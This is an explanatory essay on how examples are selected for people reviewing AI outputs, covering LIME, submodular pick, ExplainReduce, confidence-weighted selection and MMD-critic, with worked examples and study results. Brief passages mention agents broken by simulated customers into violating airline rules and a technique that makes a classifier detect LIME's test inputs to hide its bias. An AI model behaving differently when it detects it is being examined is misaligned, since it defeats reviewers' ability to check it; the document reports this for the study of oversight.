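# Choosing examples for people to review when they judge AI systems

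## Why must someone choose which examples a person reviews?

People review a machine-learning system by reading some of its outputs and judging from them how it behaves. They rarely read all of them. If a system has produced 10,000 outputs and a person needs one minute for each, reviewing them all would take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. In 20 minutes, a person can review only 20 outputs, or 0.2%.

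The *system under review* is the model or agent that a person, the *reviewer*, is trying to judge. An *example* is one input together with the system's output, or one recorded run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps). The *budget* is the limit on how much the reviewer can read, measured in examples or minutes. A *selector*, which may be a rule, an algorithm or another model, decides which examples the reviewer sees within that limit. This choice can strongly affect the verdict. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with 20 minutes could see only errors or no errors, depending on the selector.

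### Output grows faster than reading time

Software companies already face this problem with their own code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting). Ten months later, the company had nearly reached the target. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed were increasingly approving without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible harm by that measure. However, the study covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no cap on what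 its engineers could spend on the tools.

Data from public code supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects, and finds that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. Changes with traces of AI authorship typically had a lower review rate than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts produce much of it.

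People tend to try to read everything, even when they don't have time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with twelve psychologists and computer scientists who had graded student work before. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI grader that had marked 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and one complained that "you still had to read everything."

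After reflection, all four workshop groups proposed checking a subset. They wanted to see tests with zero or full points and answers unlike any other, because they expected the grader to do worse on these. One group wanted to look for students whom the grader had wrongly failed. Some participants also proposed the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, but that is no reason to expect errors in them. This qualitative study described what twelve people tried and wanted, but did not measure which of their subsets would have caught the most mistakes.

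### A good score does not replace reading

Developers usually test a classifier on data they kept out of its training. This gives a single accuracy figure that covers every test case, so it might seem to remove the need to choose examples for a person to read.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a public collection of messages from online discussion groups. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but that figure was badly misleading because its decisions were based partly on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class.

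The words come from the technical headers at the top of each message. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that almost every group can be distinguished just by how often headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" appear in it. A classifier can therefore learn which group a message came from without learning anything about its subject. The test posts came from the same collection and carried the same headers, so a classifier could score well by relying on them.

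Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each side of the question, none of which contained the headers. Accuracy on these pages fell to 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who chose by the original test would have picked the version that was less accurate on the web pages.

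Newer systems have the same problem in a more complicated form. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the fault or copied the repair from the project's later history, and it gets the same pass mark either way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 13 models on an airline customer-service test. Half of the 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Without them, the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published score was too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, and only the conversation records could show that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules about four times as often.

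### What a local explanation adds

Reading examples is necessary, but reading alone would not have exposed the newsgroup classifier's flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groce and colleagues, in which subjects looked at many mistakes on the same collection of posts and still did not notice what was wrong with the collection. Nothing in a misclassified post marks the word that determined the classifier's decision.

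A *local explanation* is a short account of one output, usually a few features of the input with a weight for each. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) contrasts local methods, which explain a specific decision, with global ones, which describe the model's general behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues produced their local explanations with a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only submits inputs to the classifier and collects the answers, without access to the classifier's internals.

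To explain one post, LIME makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted. It submits every copy to the classifier and records the probability that comes back. Copies that stay close to the original count for more. If x is the original post and z a copy, the copy's weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D measures the distance between the two texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then looks for a simple formula g that imitates the classifier f on these copies. The formula is linear: each word that is present adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The best g is the one that minimises the weighted squared error, summed over all copies:

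Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

g may also use at most K words, because people can't take in a formula with thousands of terms. The explanation consists of these words and their weights. The method first picks the words with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism. The probability falls to around 0.6 for copies without "Posting" but stays near 0.9 for copies without "God". The fitted formula will therefore give "Posting" a large weight and "God" almost none, and a reader who knows nothing about machine learning can see that something is wrong.

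All of this depends on the explanation being *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the system used. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had restricted to ten features per input, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. They conceded that no linear formula will describe a classifier well if its behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They also conceded that LIME, which explains images by hiding patches of them, cannot account for a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tint is in every patch.

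Repeated runs of the method on the same input can produce different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the many variants developed since the 2016 paper, lists this instability as one of the method's main problems, alongside poor fidelity to the original model. The 2016 paper had called the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight. Another review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), attributes much of the instability to the random deletions and describes variants that choose their copies more carefully and get steadier results. A selector that ranks examples by their explanations may therefore choose a different set for the reviewer if someone runs it again.

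### What the review is for

Even when each output can be explained, someone must still choose which outputs to explain. The choice depends on the reviewer's goal, which may be to understand how the system decides, estimate how often it fails, or find failures. These goals are easy to confuse, and a set of examples that serves one well can be nearly useless for another.

To understand what a classifier has learned, a reviewer needs varied examples. If the classifier relies on the word "Posting" in all 20 newsgroup posts the reviewer sees, the reviewer misses the other cues it used, such as the names of frequent posters. To estimate the failure rate, the reviewer needs a random sample, so that the share of errors in the sample reflects the share in the whole. But a random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of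 containing no errors. A reviewer looking for errors does better with the most suspicious outputs, but cannot use them to estimate the failure rate, because finding 15 errors in 20 such outputs does not mean that the system fails 75% of the time.

Kirgis and colleagues also note that different purposes require different amounts of proof. For example, a search for cases in which a coding agent deleted a database should above all avoid missing any. A few confirmed incidents are enough to establish the danger, and people can easily check each flagged case and discard the false alarms. A claim about how some behaviour affects an agent's success needs stronger evidence, because false alarms and missed cases both bias the result.

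The same tension appears in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. They accept that nobody can read every record in a large collection, and recommend sampling either at random or by strategy. If mental-health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but matter a great deal, they should make up more than 5% of the sample. Deliberately including more of them helps reviewers understand how the chatbot handles a crisis, but makes the sample unsuitable for measuring how common crises are. Dubois and colleagues also insist that this kind of exploratory reading is not rigorous evidence until someone follows it with systematic statistics.

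By this standard, the workshop participants had mostly designed searches for failures. Zero marks, full marks and odd answers are sensible places to look for a grader's mistakes, but the university could not have learned from any of those subsets how many of the 82 marks were wrong.

### Who does the choosing

Reviewers can choose examples for themselves only to some extent. Nobody can choose among 10,000 outputs without a sort order, a filter or a search box, and whoever or whatever supplies it largely determines what they choose. Besides the reviewer, there are four kinds of selector: chance, a fixed algorithm, another model, and the system under review.

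Chance has no theory of where the faults lie. That is its weakness in a search and its strength in an estimate.

A fixed algorithm applies one stated rule to every example. Submodular pick, for example, which Ribeiro and colleagues published with LIME, chooses examples whose explanations jointly cover the most important features. Anyone can inspect such a rule, but it finds only what its designer thought to specify. Dubois and colleagues suspected that agents were refusing to carry out hacking exercises, so they searched the records for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but manual reading showed that it had missed others because models, especially those from different generations, worded their refusals differently.

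Another model can read for meaning, which avoids the problem of wording. The appendix to *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) contains a prompt that uses a language model this way. The model receives a batch of questions and answers, a cost for correcting each answer, and a total budget, but not the correct answers. It must pick the answers most likely to contain an error and list only their item numbers, with no explanation. A person who corrects those answers doesn't learn why the model picked them or which answers it passed over.

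The system under review can end up choosing the examples without anyone quite intending it. Several workshop participants asked for the AI grader's confidence in each mark, and one wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". Reviewing those marks first may well be a good use of 20 minutes if the grader's confidence tracks its accuracy. But the confidence comes from the same grader the person is supposed to check, so a wrong mark given with full confidence goes last in the order, where a reviewer with 20 minutes will not reach it.

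## How does submodular pick choose examples under a fixed budget?

*Submodular pick* counts a feature only once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. Once a reviewer has seen that a classifier relies on the word "Posting", a second post that shows the same thing adds little. The method is for a reviewer who wants to understand how a classifier decides, and its budget, B, is the number of explanations this person is willing to read. A long post and a short one therefore count the same toward the budget. Ribeiro and colleagues used the name SP-LIME for the combination of submodular pick with LIME.

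### Scoring a set of explanations

The method first runs LIME on every candidate output. It puts the results in a table W with one row per output and one column per feature, which for text is a word. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of the weight LIME gave word j in its explanation of output i, or zero if the explanation does not contain the word. Most entries are zero because each explanation has only a few words.

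Each feature then gets an importance score, which is the square root of its column total:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

A word scores highly if it appears in many explanations or has large weights in a few. Its score is the square root of its total weight across explanations, which narrows the differences between words. A word with weight 1 in 100 explanations scores 10, while a word with weight 1 in a single explanation scores 1.

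Words work as columns in this table because a word such as "Posting" is the same in every post where it appears. A patch of pixels in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so the columns for images would have to represent something that can be compared across photographs, such as colour histograms. Ribeiro and colleagues left that to future work.

The *coverage* of a chosen set V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

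c(V) = Σ_j I_j · [W_ij > 0 for at least one i in V]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the set of at most B explanations with the highest coverage.

Generating the explanations takes most of the computing time. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took just under three seconds to explain one output of a large random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees that vote), and about ten minutes for one image classified by Google's Inception network. At those speeds, 10,000 outputs would take about eight hours for the forest and 69 days for the image network. Faster hardware reduces the time, as does running the method on a random subset of the outputs. But any feature that occurs only outside the subset has no column in W, so the reviewer cannot see it.

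### A worked example

This example has five explanations, x1 to x5, and five features, f1 to f5. Each feature has a weight of 1 in every explanation where it appears, so its importance is the square root of the number of explanations that include it. Feature f2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Feature f3 appears in two, for an importance of √2 ≈ 1.414. The other three features appear once each and have an importance of 1. The total importance is about 6.414.

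*Greedy selection* adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most. The table shows the coverage each explanation would add in each round.

| Explanation | Features | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | f1, f2 | 3 | 1 | 1 (picked) |
| x2 | f2, f3 | 3.414 (picked) | – | – |
| x3 | f2, f3 | 3.414 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | f2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x5 | f4, f5 | 2 | 2 (picked) | – |

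In the first round x2 and x3 tie, and the algorithm takes x2 because it comes first. The value of x3 then drops from 3.414 to zero, since x2 already covers both of its features. The second pick is x5, which adds two new features. A reviewer with a budget of two sees x2 and x5, which cover 5.414 of the total 6.414, or 84%. A third pick, x1, would cover the rest.

A selector that ranked the explanations by their individual scores would have shown x2 and x3. The reviewer would have seen the same two features twice, and coverage would have been 53%.

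### How close greedy selection comes to the best set

Anyone can find the best pair from five explanations by comparing all ten pairs, but with 10,000 explanations and a budget of 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does it in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The pick problem is hard because it includes maximum coverage, an older NP-hard problem of choosing k sets from a list so that together they contain as many items as possible. The pick problem becomes maximum coverage when all features have the same importance, so a fast exact method for choosing explanations would also solve every maximum coverage problem.

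Greedy selection needs fewer than 200,000 calculations to choose 20 explanations from 10,000. It works well because coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a new item adds less, or at least no more, as the set grows. Schreiber, Bilmes and Noble (2019), in *apricot*, a paper about software that picks representative subsets of large datasets, give the formal definition. If X is part of a larger set Y, and v is an item outside Y, then

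f(X ∪ {v}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {v}) − f(Y)

Coverage meets this condition because any feature missing from the larger set Y is also missing from the smaller set X, so v adds to X every feature it adds to Y. Coverage is also *monotone*, meaning it never falls when the set grows.

These two properties are enough to show how far greedy selection can fall short. Call the highest possible coverage with B explanations OPT, and suppose that the algorithm has reached coverage C so far. If it could add all B explanations of the best set at once, coverage would rise to at least OPT, a gain of at least OPT − C. Because coverage is submodular, the separate gains of those B explanations add up to at least that much. At least one of them must therefore have a gain of (OPT − C)/B or more. The algorithm always takes the largest gain on offer, so each pick closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap. After B picks,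 the gap is at most

(1 − 1/B)^B · OPT

which is always less than OPT/e, where e is about 2.718. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage.

The guarantee is somewhat better for small budgets. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives it as 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k for a set of k items, which is 75% for two items and 65% for ten.

Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose three explanations contain {f1, f2, f3}, {f4, f5, f6} and {f1, f2, f4, f5}, again with weights of 1. The algorithm starts with the third because it has the highest score. Either of the others then adds only one new feature, bringing coverage to 6.657. The first two together would have covered all six features, for a coverage of 7.657, so the algorithm achieved 87% of the best result. Seppäläinen and colleagues report that greedy selection came close to the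 optimum in their experiments, which used a related score.

The algorithm can run faster by not recalculating every candidate's gain in each round. The gain from adding an explanation never grows as the set gets larger, so its current gain can't exceed the last one calculated. The algorithm can therefore sort the candidates by their last known gains and recalculate only the top one. If its new gain is still the highest, the algorithm picks it without checking the others. Schreiber and colleagues found that this usually saves a great deal of time in later rounds. In early rounds, recalculating all the gains in parallel can be faster.

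### The test with simulated users

High coverage is useful only if it helps someone judge the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues first tested this with a program that simulated a reviewer. The program had to choose between two classifiers whose ordinary test scores didn't show which was better.

The classifiers sorted reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative, with 2,000 reviews of each product type. The researchers planted ten artificial features in the data. In the training and validation reviews, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could gain accuracy by relying on it. In the test reviews, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so it no longer helped predict the class. The researchers trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

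The simulated user saw explanations for B validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted how many of each classifier's validation predictions depended on the marked features, and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better classifier more often than any other combination. Its lead over LIME with random selection was largest when the user saw only a few reviews.

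Submodular pick's lead over random selection probably shrinks as the budget grows because a large random sample includes nearly all the features that the algorithm would have found. If the two classes are equal in size, each artificial feature appears in about 15% of the validation reviews. Five random reviews then have a 56% chance of including a given feature, and 20 have a 96% chance.

The set-up also favoured submodular pick in two ways. First, the simulated user recognised every planted feature immediately, whereas a person must work out whether a word is suspicious. Second, the planted features were common, so those the classifiers used could build up high importance scores. A misleading cue that affects only one output in 1,000 would score much lower and might be left out of the chosen set. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the method with people, who also chose better with submodular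 pick than with random examples.

### What the coverage score leaves out

The 63% guarantee applies to coverage, not to how often a reviewer will judge the system correctly. Even a set with perfect coverage can mislead a reviewer, because the coverage score leaves out several things the reviewer needs to know.

Submodular pick does not preserve how often a pattern occurs. In the worked example, the classifier used f2 in four of the five outputs and f4 in only one, but a reviewer shown two examples sees each feature once, so they look equally common. Frequency does affect a feature's importance, and therefore the order in which the algorithm picks examples, but the reviewer cannot recover it from the examples alone. One of the scores that Schreiber and colleagues describe adds up a feature's values within the chosen set and takes the square root, so a second appearance still raises the score,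 though by less than the first. A set chosen this way repeats common features more often but leaves less room for rare ones.

W also leaves out the direction of each weight, because it contains only sizes. Suppose the word "cheap" pushes a review of a kettle towards "positive" and a review of a necklace towards "negative". Once submodular pick has chosen the kettle review, adding the necklace review does not raise the score for "cheap". The reviewer may therefore see only the kettle review and conclude that the classifier always treats the word as praise.

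Submodular pick also ignores combinations of features. A classifier may treat "not" and "good" differently when they occur together. If one chosen explanation contains "not" and another contains "good", the method counts both words as covered, even if the reviewer has never seen them in the same sentence.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) pointed out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that the importance score is biased toward common words. Suppose "the" appears in 400 explanations with a weight of 0.01 each time, while "refund" appears in four with a weight of 0.5. The column totals are 4 and 2, so "the" gets an importance of 2 and "refund" only 1.41, although "refund" matters 50 times as much wherever it occurs. They also doubted that weights from different explanations are comparable at all, because the size of a weight depends on how many features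 the explanation contains and on the probability it has to reproduce.

The first alternative is a word's average weight over the explanations in which it appears. This solves the problem with "the", but it undervalues a word that is decisive for one class and irrelevant elsewhere. The second alternative multiplies the original score by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 if nearly all of a word's weight falls in outputs of one class, and close to 0 if the weight is spread over many classes.

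van der Linden and colleagues compared the scores on a classifier of short product, film and restaurant reviews and on another that sorted documents into several classes. The 2016 score did not reliably represent how the models behaved overall, and the alternatives did better. Either alternative could replace I_j without affecting the 63% guarantee, which requires only that no importance is negative. However, this comparison was about rankings of features. It did not establish that a reviewer would learn more from the examples that each ranking leads to. The second alternative could even do harm in a search for odd behaviour, since a word that pulls towards different classes in different outputs may be exactly what the reviewer should see.

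### When the explanations are wrong

Submodular pick does not check W, the table of LIME's explanations, for errors. If LIME misses a feature that the classifier uses, the feature has no entry in W and no selector can cover it. If LIME reports a feature that the classifier ignores, the algorithm uses part of the budget to show it.

A test in *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) shows how much submodular pick depends on the explainer. The test used graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, based on the features of each item and its neighbours. To explain a prediction, GraphLIME collects the items within a few links of the one being explained, records what the model predicts for each, and finds the features that best account for those predictions. It uses HSIC Lasso, which can detect non-linear relationships between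 a feature and the prediction, whereas LIME fits only linear relationships. The resulting weights fill the table W, and the square-root importance, coverage score and greedy selection are unchanged from 2016.

Huang and colleagues followed the same pattern as the earlier experiment, adding ten noise features to two collections of scientific papers and training pairs of models whose test accuracies differed by more than 5%. A simulated user then chose the model with fewer noise features in its explanations. Submodular pick chose 5 to 30 examples for each explainer, so only the explainers differed. Averaged over 200 rounds, GraphLIME identified the better model more often than LIME or GNNExplainer, an explainer designed for this type of network. The other two did only slightly better than guessing.

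LIME may have done poorly partly because its explanations included noise features. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues explained 200 predictions of models that had good accuracy despite the noise. LIME's explanations mostly contained one to four noise features, while GraphLIME's contained almost none. This cannot be the whole reason, because GNNExplainer also left out the noise and still did badly at choosing between models.

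Other work describes features that LIME overlooks. *GLIME* (2023) reports that many of the altered copies lie far from the original input, so the explanation often describes the classifier's general behaviour instead of its behaviour near that input. A quirk that affects only a few inputs would then be missing from W. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that LIME struggles to identify the variables that matter locally in a model that follows different rules in different regions. A developer can also cause such failures on purpose. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) mentions a technique by Slack and colleagues that hides a classifier's bias by detecting altered copies, so the classifier can behave differently whenever LIME is testing it.

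Explanations within one table can also vary in quality, but the coverage score treats every row of W as equally reliable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) compared LIME's explanations of different data points and found some more credible than others, which raised doubts about using them to describe a whole model.

### How unstable explanations change the picks

The instability of LIME's explanations between runs is the most frequent criticism of the method, according to *Green LIME* (2025).

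Zhou and colleagues tested how consistent repeated explanations of the same case were, using a random forest that classified tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They explained the case 100 times, with 1,000 altered copies each time, and kept the five most important features from each explanation. Only three features appeared consistently.

They also compared repeated explanations by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number of different features across both. Identical lists score 1. For one tumour case, the average over 20 runs was 0.59, so two lists of five typically shared three or four features. The results were much worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of patient records with 25 measurements per hour, or 600 features in all. The averages for two patients were 0.26 and 0.18. Two lists of five that share two features score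 0.25.

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIME on a formula whose true local weights they could calculate, and found that the lists of features varied where two features had almost the same influence. Swapping one such feature for the other hardly makes an explanation less accurate, but it can change which example the reviewer sees.

Suppose LIME explains the five outputs of the worked example again and this time leaves f3 out of the explanation of x2. The importance of f3 falls to 1. Now x1 and x3 tie with a score of 3, and the algorithm takes x1 because it comes first in the list. The second pick is x5, as before. Coverage is 5 out of 6, or 83%, almost the same as the original 84%, so the reviewer can't tell from the score that the examples now show f1 and not f3. With thousands of outputs, much of this noise averages out of the importance scores, which are based on column totals, but it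 remains in the individual rows that the algorithm picks from.

*BayLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off between consistency and speed in LIME. Generating more altered copies makes repeated explanations more consistent, but each copy adds a query to the model, and queries take up most of the running time. Submodular pick makes this trade-off harder because it needs an explanation for every candidate. With 5,000 copies per output, explaining 10,000 outputs takes 50 million queries.

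Zhou and colleagues proposed S-LIME, which generates extra copies only when it needs them. LIME adds features to an explanation one at a time. Before each addition, S-LIME runs a statistical test of whether a new set of copies could reverse the order of the top two features. If their order could change, it estimates how many copies it needs to tell them apart and starts again with that number, up to a fixed maximum. This raised the scores for the two sepsis patients from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. But the maximum in that experiment was 100,000 copies per explanation, so explaining 10,000 outputs could require a billion queries.

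*GLIME* traces much of the instability to the weights that LIME gives to altered copies. These weights are often so small that the fitting error has little effect compared with LIME's penalty on large feature weights. This undercuts the 2016 paper's argument that the weights make LIME robust to sampling noise. GLIME instead generates copies close to the original and weights them equally.

An option that takes less computation is to fix the random seed, the number that determines which copies LIME generates, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests. Every run then gives the same explanations and picks, so a second reviewer can check the first one's work. The picks still depend on an arbitrary number, but running the whole selection with several seeds would at least show which examples are picked repeatedly.

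### Covering outputs instead of features

Some of these problems arise because submodular pick counts features. Seppäläinen and colleagues kept the greedy algorithm but used it to cover outputs instead. A local explanation such as LIME's is a small formula, and a formula that fits one output often predicts the system's answers to similar inputs too. Their method, ExplainReduce, counts an output as covered if at least one of the chosen formulas predicts the system's answer to within a set error ε. The score is the share of outputs covered.

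Each output counts once, so a pattern that occurs 3,000 times weighs more than one that occurs three times. The method compares each formula's predictions with what the system actually did, so an unfaithful formula adds little to the score, as does, usually, one with the wrong sign. The score is still submodular, so the 63% guarantee still applies. On many of the problems tested, as few as five formulas were enough to imitate the full model closely. The method therefore suits a reviewer who wants to know how the system usually behaves. It is less suitable for finding rare faults, because a formula that explains three strange outputs out of 10,000 adds only 0.03% to the score.

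Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, moved in the other direction and gave extra weight to the examples on which a model is unsure. They built their selector for prompt optimisation, in which a program tries many wordings of an instruction to a language model and keeps those that score best on a small set of questions. The selector chooses the questions, and no person needs to read them. It maximises

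F(S) = Σ_j w(j) · max over i in S of sim(i, j)

Here sim(i, j) measures how similar two questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every question j in the whole pool contributes its similarity to the nearest chosen question, multiplied by a weight:

w(j) = (1 − λ) + λ · (1 − c(j))

where c(j) is the model's confidence, also between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, confidence has no effect. Nian and colleagues used 0.5, so a question on which the model has no confidence counts twice as much as one on which it is completely confident.

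This selector would be difficult to copy for human review because its confidence measure uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which somebody must already know. A second selector in the same study avoids this by asking the model for its four best guesses and a probability for each. It then chooses the questions where the most probable guess has the lowest probability.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers with the optimised instructions on two mathematics tests and one science test. The small sets had 75 questions for each mathematics test and 20 for the science test, and the large sets had 262 and 40.

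| How the questions were chosen | Small sets | Large sets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Similarity only (λ = 0) | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Similarity weighted towards low confidence | 67.8 | 66.4 |
| Lowest stated confidence only | 67.3 | 67.9 |

The weighted version was two points better than random choice with small sets and no better with large ones. Nian and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, and on the 198-question science test, the weighted version's lead with the small set was about six correct answers. Similarity alone was no better than random choice with small sets and three points worse with large ones. With large sets, the best of these four selectors took the questions with the lowest stated confidence and did not try to vary them. Anchor-Points, an earlier method for approximating a full benchmark with fewer questions, did slightly better, at 68.0.

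## What other rules choose examples for a person to see?

Submodular pick chooses a set of examples that covers as many important features as possible. Other rules serve different goals, and the goal also determines what the reviewer misses. Some rules choose a set that represents the whole collection, or one that leads the reader to a particular belief. Others choose the inputs that most strongly activate one part of a network, or the moments when an agent's choice mattered most.

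### Prototypes and criticisms

A *prototype* is a real example that stands in for many others because it resembles them. A *criticism* is a real example that the prototypes represent badly. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that people need both, because prototypes alone rarely convey a complex collection. Their method, MMD-critic, picks the prototypes first and then the criticisms.

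MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. It requires a similarity function k(x, y), or kernel, which is high for similar examples and close to zero for unrelated ones. If the full collection has n examples x and the chosen set S has m examples s, then

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, s_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(s_i, s_j)

The first sum covers all pairs within the full collection, the second all pairs of one example from the collection and one from S, and the third all pairs within S. The first term is the same whichever examples the method chooses, so minimising the discrepancy means maximising

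J(S) = (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, s_j) − (1/m²) Σ k(s_i, s_j)

The first part rewards prototypes that resemble many examples. The second penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

Suppose a system has produced ten outputs: six of type A, three of type B and one of type C. Let the similarity be 1 for two outputs of the same type and 0 otherwise. Greedy selection on J takes an A first, then a B, then a second A.

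| Chosen set | J | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| A, B | 0.400 | 0.060 |
| A, A, B | 0.444 | 0.016 |
| A, B, C | 0.333 | 0.127 |

If each type had its own feature, submodular pick would take C third, because a second A covers nothing new. MMD-critic picks a second A instead, because two As and one B match the six-to-three ratio in the collection. Its selection keeps some information about how common each pattern is, but leaves out the rare output.

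The search for criticisms can bring that output back. It uses the witness function, which compares how strongly an example resembles the collection with how strongly it resembles the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, x_i) − (1/m) Σ k(x, s_j)

With A, A and B as prototypes, f is −0.07 for the As, −0.03 for the Bs and 0.10 for C. The method selects examples where f is far from zero in either direction, so it selects C. It also adds a term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity table, which is higher when the criticisms differ from one another. Without this term, the criticisms could all come from a small cluster of nearly identical unusual examples.

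Greedy selection has the 63% guarantee here only if J is monotone and submodular, which depends on the kernel. Jitkrittum (2017), in reading-group slides on the paper, lists sufficient conditions for this. One is that the similarity between two different examples be at most an example's similarity to itself divided by n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3. With 10,000 examples, that limit is about one trillionth of an example's similarity to itself. A kernel that falls off fast enough can meet it, but then hardly any two examples count as similar. The guarantee is therefore little use for large collections, although greedy selection may still work well on them.

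Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on a collection of handwritten digits, using a program that gave each new digit the label of the nearest prototype. The program's error rate was similar to or lower than with prototypes from two older methods, and it fell especially fast as the first few prototypes were added. In a collection of dog photographs, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

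The method takes a lot of computation when the collection is large. *ProtoBandit* (2022) describes this bottleneck in MMD-critic and two later selectors, ProtoDash and SPOTgreedy, which all have to compare candidates with the whole collection in each round of their greedy search.

### The pilot study of criticisms

Kim and colleagues also ran a small test with people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and one new image, and the participant had to choose the new image's group. In one condition, participants saw 100 images per species. The other three conditions used equal numbers of images: prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, or a random selection. Every participant worked under all four conditions.

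| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants took the longest when they saw 100 images per species, and they did no better than with a random selection. Criticisms seemed to improve accuracy further, but they added about 20 seconds per question.

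However, the paper reports only four participants, all men, and one of the slides that Jitkrittum reproduces gives the number as three. Each participant answered 18 questions after three practice ones. If these were spread evenly over the conditions, four participants gave about 18 answers per condition, so the gap between 75% and 87.5% was about two answers, too few to show that criticisms help. NIPS (2016) published its referees' reports, and one referee noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. Another thought the search for criticisms looked like outlier detection and wanted a comparison with existing outlier-detection methods. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

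Participants also learned what the groups of images looked like, whereas someone judging an AI system needs to know what the system does with them. According to Poché and colleagues, most methods select prototypes without using the model at all, so they give an overview of the data. (Some models, such as the text classifier ProtoTEx, have prototypes built into them.) A reviewer can partly get around this by running the selector separately on each group of outputs, such as all the posts a classifier labelled "atheism". Even then, a criticism is only an unusual example, which the system may have handled correctly, and a mistake the system makes all the time will appear among the prototypes.

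The reviewer may also misread why examples belong together. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may think they are grouped by colour when the model is using their shape. MMD-critic has this problem because its kernel usually compares long lists of numbers from a neural network (2,048 per image in the pilot study), and nobody can tell from two photographs which of these numbers are similar.

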